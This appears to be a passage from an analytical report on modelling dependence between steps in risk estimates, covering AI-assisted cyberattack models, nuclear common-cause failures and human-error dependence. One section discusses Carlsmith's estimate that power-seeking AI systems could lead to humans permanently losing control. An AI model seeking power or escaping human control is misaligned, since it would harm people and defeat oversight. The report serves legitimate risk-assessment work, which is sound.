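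Suppose that preparation is good in 20% of attempts. Four later steps each have a 60% chance of success after good preparation and a 10% chance after poor preparation, so each has a marginal probability of 20%. Multiplying the four marginal probabilities gives 0.0016, but the correct figure is 0.026, about 16 times higher. Experts can still reach the correct figure with success-or-failure steps if they consider all the earlier successes when estimating each step. For example, they would raise the probability of the fourth step because an attacker who had passed the first three had probably prepared well. An expert who considered only the previous step would get 0.0128, about half the correct figure.

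Another difficulty arises when attackers use a tactic several times. Intruders may have to move from one computer to another repeatedly, and a method that works once will probably work again. The experts gave a single probability that all such moves succeed, so they had to guess how many moves there would be and how much each success would raise the chance of the next. This keeps the number of questions manageable but leaves the hardest judgments about dependence to the experts' intuition, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge may lower the quality of the answers.

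### "Conditional" steps and "independent" parameters

In a 2026 online discussion of the models, Jakub Krys, one of their authors, called it a limiting assumption "that all parameters are independent". The papers ask for conditional probabilities, which is compatible with his statement because the two concern different things.

A step is an event, and a parameter is a number in the model, such as the probability of that event or the number of attackers. If an expert gives step two a 40% chance after success at step one, that figure already reflects the dependence between the two events. But the expert may be unsure of the 40% and of the figures for the other steps. Treating the parameters as independent means assuming that if one figure is too low, the others are no more likely to be too low. It also rules out the kind of link that Krys was discussing, where the number of attacks rises when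 attacks become more profitable.

The models allow for dependence between the outcomes of steps, provided that the experts gave conditional answers. They mostly ignore dependence between the parameters, although the shared benchmark scores and the rule of one expert per run do link these to some extent.

Krys also explained that the team hadn't used copulas because they would add parameters for the experts to estimate, and the team wasn't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm from any bad estimates. That worry is reasonable, but leaving out the correlation is also an estimate, since it sets the correlation to zero.

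### Asking experts for the total instead

The remark about independence was part of a reply to the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, who doubted that so much structure was worthwhile. Roger guessed that experts would give better answers if they learned everything known about an AI model and then estimated the annual damage directly. They would have far more information than two benchmark scores. They could also allow for feedback that fixed factors miss. A very profitable attack would attract many more attempts, while heavy losses would push defenders to improve. The first effect is a positive dependence between factors and the second a negative one.

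Krys replied that the experts in SaferAI's workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. The breakdown also shows where the risk comes from, which a single total can't do. But he conceded that these gains might be lost when the model combines the narrow answers. He agreed that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static, though he wasn't confident that asking experts for the total would handle feedback any better.

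Roger thought that the ease of agreeing on narrow questions was a poor reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every part and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a structure chosen by the organizers hides that disagreement. Krys answered that experts who disagree about a total may be picturing different scenarios, and that narrow questions help prevent this.

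One advantage of Roger's proposal is that an expert who believes that AI skills rise together can allow for this in a total without specifying a correlation. But nobody can check whether the expert did so. Asking for both a total and estimates of the steps would help. A direct total far above the product of the steps would suggest that the steps leave out dependence or some routes, or that the total is exaggerated, and the experts' reasons might show which. Krys said that the team would like to use totals this way to calibrate the detailed models, but hadn't yet had the time or the money to pay for the experts.

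### Other ways of handling linked steps

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, relies more heavily on explicit links. It proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate how close an AI system is to an intolerable level of risk. Its example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain information or access. The variables include the credibility of the message, the type of attacker, the detection rate of defenses and how quickly defenders adapt. A variable can have several levels instead of just success and failure, so the network can directly represent the quality of early work.

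Such a network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If capability were a common parent of all the steps in the five-step example, entering a success at step one would update the probability of high capability and, with it, the probabilities of success at the other four steps. SaferAI's networks can't do this in general, because the experts supplied only the probabilities needed for the total.

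Modeling dependence requires more estimates. With capability as a common parent, the five-step example needs 11 numbers instead of five: the chance that capability is high, and two success probabilities for each step. The number grows quickly in more detailed networks. One variable in the phishing illustration, the increase in the volume of attacks, has four levels. If it depended on three other variables with four levels each, there would be 64 combinations of those variables' levels and 192 probabilities to estimate. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough data to fill in a complex network. They suggest testing a network by entering only the evidence available before a known attack and checking whether it would have predicted the attack.

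*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of exact figures. Assessors trace a path from an AI system's abilities to a harm. They may also examine how pairs of abilities combine and consult a list of mechanisms by which risks spread. The list includes "correlation", as when many healthcare providers adopt similar AI models and the same group of patients is disadvantaged at all of them. These tools are optional, as are Bayesian networks, so the treatment of dependence varies with the depth of the assessment. If each likelihood band covers a factor of ten, ignoring the hidden capability level in the five-step example would put the scenario two bands too low. When assessors disagree, the method favors the highest reasonable estimate. This provides some margin against underestimates, but the margin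 isn't based on how strongly the steps depend on each other.

Murray and colleagues quote the same framework's formula for likelihood, which multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance of misuse given that it exists, and the chance of harm given misuse. The last two factors are explicitly conditional, and with only three factors there are few opportunities to use a marginal probability by mistake. But the last factor covers the entire attack, so the assessor has to judge a whole chain of steps at once.

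In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers led by Mikel Rodriguez assessed AI's effect on cyberattacks without using probabilities of success. According to Murray and colleagues, the researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose representative attack chains. Experts then identified the bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

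Models add the costs of an attack's steps but multiply their probabilities, so dependence between steps does not change the average total cost. Suppose each of five steps costs $10,000 with a 20% chance and $100,000 otherwise. The average total is $410,000 whether or not the steps are independent. Dependence does, however, affect who can afford the attack. An attacker with $50,000 can finish only if all five steps cost $10,000, which has a probability of 0.00032 if the steps are independent and 0.0328 if they share the hidden capability level. A cost model that ignores dependence therefore gives a sound average, but not a sound estimate of how many poorly funded attackers will complete the attack.

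Biological models can also be built from either separate stages or larger blocks. The 2026 model by Anterola and colleagues multiplies stages but holds the attacking team's skill fixed. Murray and colleagues also describe 2025 estimates by Luca Righetti and John Halstead, which start from a hypothetical controlled trial. In that trial, AI raises the share of science undergraduates who can complete a demanding laboratory project by 10 percentage points. Righetti and Halstead estimate how much such a result would increase the risk of a deliberately caused epidemic. Because the trial would cover the whole project, its result would include any dependence between the project's stages. The rest of the scenario, from a person's intention to the eventual harm, would still need separate estimates, and success in the laboratory might be linked to those parts as well.

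### Whether experts supply the conditional probabilities

All the methods that multiply conditional probabilities rely on people giving estimates that take the stated conditions into account. SaferAI's results suggest that estimators don't always do this. Murray and colleagues report that one human expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from an AI model that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too. In each case the estimator failed to account for a stated condition, and the success of an earlier step is a less conspicuous condition than a baseline figure printed next to the question.

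To test one reviewer's attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person and shows only that an expert can recognize a wrong number. It doesn't show that an expert would notice a marginal probability used in place of a conditional one, because that would look plausible.

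Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized Nate Silver's forecast about Donald Trump as an example of what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". He claims that someone can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough stages and multiplying their probabilities. He attributes this to people not fully updating on the success of earlier stages, being reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and forgetting that an outcome can happen without all the listed stages.

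Only the first of these is a failure to allow for dependence. The second can distort the total just as much by itself. If six stages each have a true conditional probability of 95%, the total is 74%, but an estimator who cautiously puts each stage at 80% gets 26%. Correcting that 26% for dependence might bring it closer to the truth by accident, but the estimates for each stage would still be too low.

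The best-known dispute over the fallacy in AI risk concerns a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

The premises begin with the feasibility of building such systems, continue with the incentives to build them and the difficulty of making them safe, and end with humans permanently losing control. Some critics thought the overall probability was far too low and suspected the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith had stated the probabilities as conditional, so multiplying them was correct. The question was whether each probability was as high as it should be if the earlier premises were true. Carlsmith later raised the overall probability to more than 10%.

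One reviewer used the same six premises and got a very different result:

65% × 90% × 75% × 90% × 80% × 95% ≈ 30%

This counts against the idea that dividing a question into stages necessarily gives a low answer. The two estimators agreed on the first and last premises and differed on the other four by factors of 1.1 to 2. All four differences went in the same direction, so together they produced a sixfold difference in the final estimate. A general outlook on AI can be a shared cause of the estimates, just as capability is a shared cause of the outcomes. The reviewer also put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%, because some routes to one don't pass through all six premises. This is Yudkowsky's third point, and the reviewer kept the stages and added a separate allowance for those routes.

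Experiments on compound events suggest that people who estimate a total directly make the opposite error. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people choices between bets on drawing colored marbles from a bag. One bet had a 50% chance of success on a single draw. Another required seven successes in a row at 90% each, which gave it a 48% chance overall (0.9^7). Most people preferred the second bet, though it was slightly worse. Most also preferred the 50% bet to one that required at least one success in seven tries at 10% each, which had a 52% chance. People seem to start from the probability of a single draw and adjust too little, so they overestimate the chance that every step in a chain succeeds and underestimate the chance that at least one of several alternatives does.

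The draws were independent and the participants knew the exact odds, so multiplying was the right method and intuition was wrong. The steps of an attack are not independent, and their exact odds are unknown. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Roger's proposal, since an expert who estimates the total probability of a long chain may overestimate it. The same caution applies to part of SaferAI's method, because the single probability for repeated uses of one tactic is also a direct judgment of a compound event. If an expert overestimated a chain that an analyst underestimated by multiplying the step probabilities, the two errors could partly cancel, but they may not be the same size.

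In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten numerical problems, either directly or by decomposition, which meant estimating parts and multiplying them. Decomposition improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but it often made estimates of other quantities worse. The risk of a rare attack is extreme and uncertain, which favors decomposition, but the participants estimated quantities, not chains of conditional probabilities.

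Krys points to three studies of probability judgments, from 1988, 1994 and 1996, that a standard textbook on the subject cites in favor of decomposition, but he notes that they are old and may not apply to models like SaferAI's. A more direct test would be to ask one group of experts how likely a step is to succeed given that the earlier steps succeeded, and another group how likely it is to succeed for an average attacker. If the answers matched, either the steps are independent or the first group ignored the condition. SaferAI asked only the first question, so its data can't show how much dependence its experts assumed.

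## Common-cause failures in reactor operating records

SaferAI's experts had to judge how much success at one step changes the chance of success at the next. Reactor analysts can count equipment failures instead, because nuclear plants have reported them for decades. A plant has several pumps for the same emergency task so that it can lose one without harm. If each of three pumps fails 1% of the times it is needed, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million.

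Analysts gave up that calculation because redundant pumps often share a design, a maintenance crew and a manual, and may stand in the same room. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) counts 405 events at US plants between 1997 and 2020 in which one cause disabled or degraded two or more components of the same system. In 69 of them, every component in the group failed completely. The counts come from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC.

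### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the seal around some cables. The cables ran through a room directly below the control room that Units 1 and 2 shared. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the fire damaged about 1,600 cables, including 628 that were important to safety. It burned for about seven and a half hours. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) recounts that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's.

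Unit 1 had several ways to cool its core in an emergency, but their power and control cables passed through the same area, so a single fire there could disable the systems and their backups. An analyst who multiplied the systems' separate chances of failure would have missed this and found the loss of all of them extremely improbable. In *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), the nuclear engineer David Lochbaum draws the general lesson that a common cause can defeat multiple barriers.

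The core survived because operators improvised, opening relief valves to lower the reactor's pressure so that the condensate booster pumps, part of the plant's ordinary water supply, could feed it. An event tree published by the NRC shows how narrowly the core escaped damage. The relief valves later failed closed and cut off this water too, until workers repaired them. Normal shutdown cooling began at 9:10 the next morning.

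Before the fire, regulators had adopted a fire-protection rule in 1971 and, in February 1974, issued guidance on keeping electrical systems physically independent, according to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). But Browns Ferry received its construction permit in 1966, before either document, and Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) observe in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* that many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before it. Regulators later required US plants to separate redundant safety cables by at least 20 feet of clear space, or to protect them with barriers and fire-fighting systems.

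### How the Reactor Safety Study handled dependence

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) came out in October of the same year. It used event trees and fault trees, diagrams of how smaller failures combine into an accident, to estimate the chance of a complete core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Because the aim was to assess risk, the team was willing to accept errors of about a factor of ten in the failure rates of individual components.

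For failures that might be linked in unknown ways, the team used a bounding method. The lower bound was the plain product, and the upper bound was the Fréchet upper bound, the smallest of the separate probabilities. The estimate was the geometric mean of the two:

estimate = √(lower bound × upper bound)

For the three pumps, the bounds are 0.000001 and 0.01, so the estimate is 0.0001. This is 100 times the plain product.

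The method is quick, and it can't produce an answer outside the possible range for positively dependent failures. But the formula doesn't account for how strongly the failures are linked. It gives the same estimate for three identical pumps in one room as for three different pumps in separate buildings. Each additional pump with a 1% chance of failure also cuts the estimate tenfold, even though a fire that destroys three pumps in a room would probably destroy a fourth.

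A less obvious problem arises if the analyst treats the two bounds as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution. The geometric mean is then the median, but calculating expected harm requires the mean, which is about 0.005, or 50 times higher. The gap is so large because the bounds for three pumps differ by a factor of 10,000.

Reviewers disagreed about the study as a whole. In 1978 Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues' *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which the NRC had requested, supported the general approach but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. In January 1979 the NRC accepted many of the criticisms and withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. A later report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, replied that the study's risk figures were probably too high, and that if they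 were too low, they were low by a factor of less than four. In 1982 a consulting firm, Science Applications, concluded that the study's figures were too low. An industry institute then estimated that the firm's own figures were 30 times too high.

These disputes were about much more than dependence, so they don't show how accurate the geometric mean was. Analysts soon had alternatives that could use operating records. An NRC report on dependent failures presents the geometric mean alongside the beta-factor model and a shock model named after statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin.

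### The beta-factor model

Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* explains why several components fail together by separating the root cause from the coupling factor. The root cause is the reason a component failed, such as damp air or a wrong setting. The coupling factor is whatever exposed the other components to the same root cause, such as a shared room or maintenance crew. An analyst who can name a shared cause should add it to the fault tree as its own event, such as a blockage in the pipe that feeds two pressure sensors. The beta factor covers the shared causes that are too numerous or obscure to list.

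Let Q be the chance that a given pump fails. The model divides it into an independent part and a part due to causes that disable every pump in the group:

Q = Q(independent) + Q(shared)

The beta factor, β, is the shared part as a fraction of the whole:

β = Q(shared) ÷ Q

So the shared part is βQ, and the independent part is (1 − β)Q. All three pumps fail if the shared cause occurs, or if each of them fails independently. When the probabilities are small, the analyst can add the two possibilities:

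P(all three fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^3

With Q at 0.01 and β at 0.05, this is:

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.0095^3 = 0.0005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.0005

Although only one pump failure in 20 comes from a shared cause, the chance of losing all three pumps is about 500 times the 0.000001 it would be if failures were independent. Once one pump has failed, the second has about a 6% chance of failing, but once two have failed, the third has about an 85% chance. This is because two failures are strong evidence of a shared cause, just as early successes were evidence of high capability in the five-step example.

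Adding pumps also cannot lower the risk below a certain point. With a fourth pump, the chance of total failure would still be almost exactly 0.0005. To lower it further, the plant would have to reduce Q or β, for instance by moving a pump to another room or buying one of a different design.

Engineers can estimate β from failure records, expert judgment or a checklist. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for a safety system's logic units, and 1% to 10% for its sensors and the devices that carry out its commands.

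Rausand describes two weaknesses of this model. It assumes that a shared cause disables either every component or none, so it cannot represent an event that disables two pumps out of three. It can also mislead an analyst judging a safety improvement. Suppose that better separation halves β from 0.05 to 0.025. If the analyst leaves Q at 0.01, the independent part rises from 0.0095 to 0.00975, as though separating the pumps had made each one more likely to fail on its own. The C-factor model avoids this by expressing the shared part as a fraction of the independent part, so that Q falls when shared failures do.

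### Models that allow partial failures

The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each size of shared failure. For three pumps, β becomes the chance that the cause of one pump's failure also disables at least one other pump. A second parameter, γ, is the chance that it disables both others, given that it disables at least one. A group of four needs a third parameter, δ, and so on. If Q1, Q2 and Q3 are the chances of an event that disables one particular pump, one particular pair, or all three, then:

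Q1 = (1 − β) × Q

Q2 = ½ × β × (1 − γ) × Q

Q3 = β × γ × Q

The factor of ½ appears because a failed pump can belong to either of two pairs. With β at 0.05 and γ at 0.5, Q3 is 0.00025, half the beta-factor model's value. If γ is 1, the two models give the same values.

Analysts can estimate both parameters from a list of failure events. Suppose that plants with groups of three pumps report 100 events: 95 with one failed pump, three with two and two with all three. Those events contain 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 failed pumps. Twelve of the 107 failed along with another pump, so β is 12 ÷ 107, or 0.11. Six of those 12 belonged to a triple failure, so γ is 0.5. In general, if n1, n2 and n3 are the numbers of events with one, two and three failures:

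β = (2 × n2 + 3 × n3) ÷ (n1 + 2 × n2 + 3 × n3)

γ = 3 × n3 ÷ (2 × n2 + 3 × n3)

The alpha-factor model uses the same list but counts events instead of failed pumps. Each alpha factor is the fraction of events in which exactly k pumps fail:

αk = nk ÷ (n1 + n2 + n3)

In the example, α1 is 0.95, α2 is 0.03 and α3 is 0.02. Counting events makes it easier to state the uncertainty correctly, because three pumps that fail in one flood are a single observation of a shared cause. A method that counts them as three observations makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

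To turn alpha factors into probabilities, the analyst also needs Q. If the plant tests all three pumps at the same time, Rausand's formula for a triple failure reduces to:

Q3 = 3 × α3 × Q ÷ (α1 + 2 × α2 + 3 × α3)

With Q at 0.01, this is 3 × 0.02 × 0.01 ÷ 1.07, or 0.00056. The multiple Greek letter model gives the same answer from the same 100 events. If the plant tests one pump at a time and checks the others only after finding a failure, the formula becomes Q3 = α3 × Q, which gives 0.0002. The test schedule matters because it determines how many chances each kind of failure has to appear in the records.

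An analyst could skip these parameters and estimate Q3 directly by dividing the number of triple failures by the number of times all three pumps were needed. That requires a count of every demand, including those with no failures, whereas the analyst can estimate the alpha factors from a list of failures alone.

### Shock models

Shock models describe how the shared failures come about. In the binomial failure rate model, shocks such as floods or voltage surges strike the whole group at random. Each component then fails with probability p, independently of the others. Some versions add lethal shocks, which disable everything. If ordinary shocks occur at a rate μ and lethal shocks at a rate ω, the rates of shocks that disable exactly two pumps and all three pumps are:

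rate of double failures = 3 × μ × p² × (1 − p)

rate of triple failures = μ × p³ + ω

This has the same structure as the hidden-capability example, since the components are independent once the analyst knows whether a shock has occurred. Suppose an ordinary shock accompanies one demand in 1,000 and p is 0.5. Shocks then account for 5% of each pump's failures, as in the beta-factor example, but the probability that all three pumps fail is only 0.00013, about a quarter of the beta-factor result, because many of the shocks leave at least one pump working. If every shock were lethal, the model would be the same as the beta-factor model.

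Estimating p is harder than counting, because nobody records a shock that disables nothing. Analysts infer it from the average number of failures in the shocks that they did see. For three pumps:

average failures per recorded shock = 3p ÷ [1 − (1 − p)³]

If the records contain seven shocks, of which three disabled one pump, three disabled two and one disabled all three, the average is 12 ÷ 7, or 1.71 pumps per recorded shock. A p of 0.5 fits this exactly. One shock in eight would then have disabled nothing, so the seven recorded shocks imply about eight in total. Analysts must also decide which single failures came from shocks and which were independent, and the records may not make this clear.

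The shock model needs no extra parameters for larger groups, which helps when data are sparse, but it assumes that p alone determines how many components fail. In a simulation study for the NRC, Elizabeth Kelly and Geralyn Hemphill tested several of these methods on sparse data like those from real plants. The binomial failure rate estimates did best when common-cause failures were extremely rare, though they could be too low when failures did not follow the model's pattern. Beta-factor estimates tended to be too high. A review for Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, recommends a more flexible model that estimates a separate rate for each number of simultaneous failures.

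### What the US records contain

Ma and Kvarfordt base their estimates on failures from 2006 to 2020. For motor-driven pumps that failed to start, they had about 340 independent failures and four common-cause events. Not all of the four were clear-cut, and the database lets an ambiguous event count in fractions. Three degraded pumps, for example, might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple. Analysts also convert events in larger groups to the group size they are studying. For groups of two pumps, the four events come to about 1.35 double failures, compared with 144.9 single failures.

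So few events could give an erratic answer, so Ma and Kvarfordt combine them with a prior, an initial estimate based on all kinds of components. For groups of two, the prior has the same weight as 0.469 double failures and 22.4 single ones. The estimate is then:

α2 = (0.469 + 1.35) ÷ (0.469 + 1.35 + 22.4 + 144.9) = 0.0108

About 1.1% of failure events in a pair of pumps therefore disable both. The 90% range runs from 0.17% to 2.6%, a factor of 15. For pumps that stopped within an hour of starting, the records contain 32.5 independent failures and no common-cause events. Ma and Kvarfordt still obtain an α2 of 0.85%. This value comes from the prior, because finding no common-cause events among so few failures is weak evidence that they can't happen.

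| Component and type of failure | α2 in groups of two | α3 in groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for all components | 2.1% | 0.47% |
| Motor-driven pumps, failure to start | 1.1% | 0.51% |
| Motor-driven pumps, failure in first hour | 0.85% | 0.30% |
| Backup feedwater pumps, failure to start | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Backup feedwater air-operated valves, failure to open | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Cooling-water strainers, clogging from the environment | 8.5% | 1.8% |
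| Water-intake screens, clogging in extreme conditions | 15% | 6.1% |

The values differ by more than a factor of ten. Intake screens have the highest, probably because debris in the water reaches all of them at once. The pumps' values are lower than the textbook β of 5%, but still high enough that multiplying the separate failure probabilities would be wrong. If three pumps each have a 1% chance of failing to start, an α3 of 0.51% gives a triple common-cause failure a probability of about 0.00015 if the plant tests them together, or 0.00005 if it tests them one at a time. Those are about 150 and 50 times the 0.000001 that plain multiplication gives.

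The chance that a failure is shared depends on its cause as well as the type of component. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate separate alpha factors for five groups of causes. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the overall α2 is 1.07%, but it is 1.5% for design errors, 1.9% for human errors and 3.5% for environmental causes. An engineer should therefore be more concerned about the second pump if the first is clogged with debris than if it has a worn part. The overall factor is an average of the separate ones, weighted by each cause's share of all failures.

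Common-cause events fell from 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, which is partly why the current prior for groups of two is half the previous one. The decline also makes estimation harder, and Ma and colleagues warn that analysts may need new methods as the data run out. They planned an update for 2026, using failures from 2011 to 2025 and a separate prior for each type of component. The new priors would be lower than the present general prior for pumps and higher for valves and strainers.

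### Simulating failures that have not happened

New reactor designs have no failure records. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "zero-data problem" and addresses it by simulating the mechanisms that make components fail together. The researchers tested this approach on two emergency diesel generators, simulating a brass coupling in each generator's oil system over 40 years in 12-hour steps. Vibration slowly cracks the coupling, and maintenance workers may find the crack, miss it, or make an imperfect repair that leaves the coupling out of line. At each step, the program records whether one, both or neither of the generators has failed.

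For this mechanism, the simulation produced an average α2 of 0.23%, much lower than the industry's 1.38% for diesel generators. But only one of the 52 generator failures in the historical data involved the coupling. Bui and colleagues therefore gave the simulated value a weight of one and the industry value a weight of 51:

(1 × 0.0023 + 51 × 0.0138) ÷ 52 = 0.0136

The overall estimate fell by only 1.6%. If the mechanism had accounted for three of the 52 failures, the reduction would have been 4.8%.

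In the simulation, the chance of an imperfect repair contributed far more to the uncertainty in α2 than the physics of cracking did, which suggests that maintenance is the best place to look for ways to reduce joint failures. However, data for checking such simulations directly are usually unavailable. A simulation of attackers would also have to rely on guesses about how they behave, whereas metal fatigue follows well-studied laws.

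### Shared software

Shared causes often disable hardware gradually. In Rausand's example, damp air in a room makes every gas detector more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart in time, so an inspector who finds the first broken detector may be able to save the rest. Software gives less warning. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, point out that identical programs in identical redundant systems can fail simultaneously. A second computer running the same program protects the plant if the first one breaks, but if an unusual input exposes a programming error, both computers will make the same mistake. The NRC has long dealt with common-cause failure partly by requiring diversity, meaning systems that do the same job in different ways.

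Ma and colleagues distinguish two problems with digital control systems. Redundant copies of a program may fail together, as redundant pumps can, or a single digital system may fail and disrupt several pieces of equipment that do different jobs. They advise analysts to represent the second problem explicitly in the fault tree, since alpha factors describe groups of similar components. In fiscal year 2024, the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience could supply parameters for digital systems. The work was still in progress in July 2026.

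When an attacker uses one AI model for several different steps, those steps all depend on the model, much as different machines depend on the digital system that controls them. By the same reasoning, an analyst should include the model's capability and safeguards as separate causes in the calculation, instead of covering them with a general allowance for correlation.

### How far the comparison with AI misuse goes

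Each step of an attack faces a barrier, such as a security control, a model's safeguards or the attacker's own lack of skill, and succeeds when that barrier fails. Harm occurs only if every barrier fails, just as a reactor loses its emergency cooling only if every cooling system fails. A jump in AI capability that weakens several barriers is therefore a common cause, like the fire at Browns Ferry. For an attack, the beta factor is the fraction of a step's successes whose cause also defeats all the other barriers.

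The mathematics applies to AI misuse because it concerns events in general, but the reactor parameter values don't. Even among reactor components, α2 ranges from under 1% to 15%. An analyst who used 5% for an AI misuse scenario would have no more reason to choose it than 1% or 50%.

The usual formulas also assume that the components are interchangeable, so that any two of three pumps are equally likely to fail together. But the barriers to an attack are usually of different kinds. A more capable model might supply missing knowledge at three steps but not help with a fourth that depends on money or physical access. Different kinds of barrier can still be dependent. The cooling systems at Browns Ferry were of different kinds too, and their dependence came from cables that a list of the systems would not have included. Looking for similar sources of dependence among the barriers to an attack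 is probably more useful than choosing a single β for the whole chain.

The lack of data is a more serious obstacle. Plants regularly test their emergency pumps and report the failures, but the estimate for pumps that fail to start still depends on four common-cause events in 15 years. Nobody has a comparable record of attacks, since most attempts that fail at an early step go unnoticed. Reactor analysts can also combine 15 years of records because pumps change slowly, while AI models change so quickly that data from a few years ago may describe systems attackers no longer use.

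Attackers also adapt, unlike fires and worn bearings. A fire reaches a room full of critical cables by chance, but an attacker may look for a similar weak point and target it. Past frequencies could then understate how often one cause defeats several barriers. Defenders adapt too, and reactions such as the alarm in the earlier example create negative dependence. In a mechanical example from Rausand, two machines expose each other to heat or vibration, so when one stops for repair, the other becomes less likely to fail. The beta-factor, multiple Greek letter, alpha-factor and shock models allow only for positive dependence, so an analyst would have to model an alarm's effect separately.

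## Dependence between successive human actions in reactor studies

Reactor analysts have separate methods for the actions of the people who run a plant. After a pump fails, the operators may have to notice an alarm, choose the right procedure, start a backup pump and open a valve. These tasks differ in kind and difficulty, and the same few people carry them out in order, often under stress. An attack is more like this sequence than like three identical pumps on standby, because an attacker also has to complete different tasks in order, and the result of one can change the conditions for the next.

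The main difference is that an accident requires the operators to fail, while misuse requires the attacker to succeed. The same arithmetic applies if the attacker's success replaces the operator's error.

The most widely used formulas come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set out the technique in a draft for the NRC, and the final edition followed in 1983. An appendix treats differences in skill between operators as one source of dependence, as in the earlier example of attackers with mixed skill.

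### The five THERP levels

Swain and Guttmann want analysts to take conditional probabilities from data where data exist. Otherwise analysts can judge those probabilities directly or choose one of five levels of dependence. In the formulas below, p is the basic probability of an error, the chance of making it if the task stood alone. Each formula gives the chance of that error after an error on the previous task.

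| Level of dependence | Formula | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) ÷ 20 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) ÷ 7 | 0.144 | 0.151 | 0.229 |
| High | (1 + p) ÷ 2 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.550 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five into one formula:

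conditional probability = a + (1 − a) × p

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%.

Suppose an operator must open two valves and has a 0.003 chance of forgetting each. If the errors are independent, the chance of forgetting both is 0.000009. At low dependence, the chance of forgetting the second valve after forgetting the first is 0.053, so the chance of forgetting both is 0.00016, about 18 times the figure for independent errors. At high dependence, the chance of forgetting both is 0.0015, about 167 times that figure.

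Low dependence raises p to at least 0.05, however small p is. An error with a basic probability of one in 100,000 becomes 5,000 times more likely. THERP has no level for dependence as slight as 1%, so the decision to treat two actions as independent can matter more than the choice among the other levels. Swain and Guttmann considered this an advantage because they distrusted very low estimates of human error.

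They give the same formulas for a success that follows another success. The formulas make little difference for a trained operator, whose chance of success rises from 99% to 99.5% even at high dependence. But for an attacker whose basic chance of success is 1%, low dependence raises it to 6% and high dependence to about 50%.

The formulas can produce impossible results if an analyst uses marginal probabilities for p. Suppose the first action fails 1% of the time and the second 0.1%. At high dependence, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.5005, or about 0.005. This exceeds the Fréchet upper bound, because it is five times the second action's total chance of failure. Reversing the order gives about 0.0005. Swain and Guttmann report both results. Both are compatible with their definition of p as the chance of failure in isolation, since dependence can raise an action's overall chance of failure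 above p. An analyst who starts from marginal probabilities needs to check the answer against the bound.

THERP also accounts for dependence only on the immediately preceding task. Swain and Guttmann concede that this is not entirely valid, but they expected that task to matter most and thought the basic probabilities too uncertain to justify more detail. SaferAI's cyber models use a similar simplification.

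### How analysts choose a level

Dependence tends to be higher when tasks are close together in space or time, serve the same function, or involve people with similar training and status. When two levels of dependence seem equally suitable, Swain and Guttmann advise choosing the higher one.

An operator who works a pair of switches with both hands will either remember both or forget both, so dependence is complete for errors of forgetting. Dependence may be lower for turning a switch the wrong way, particularly if one switch turns clockwise and the other counterclockwise.

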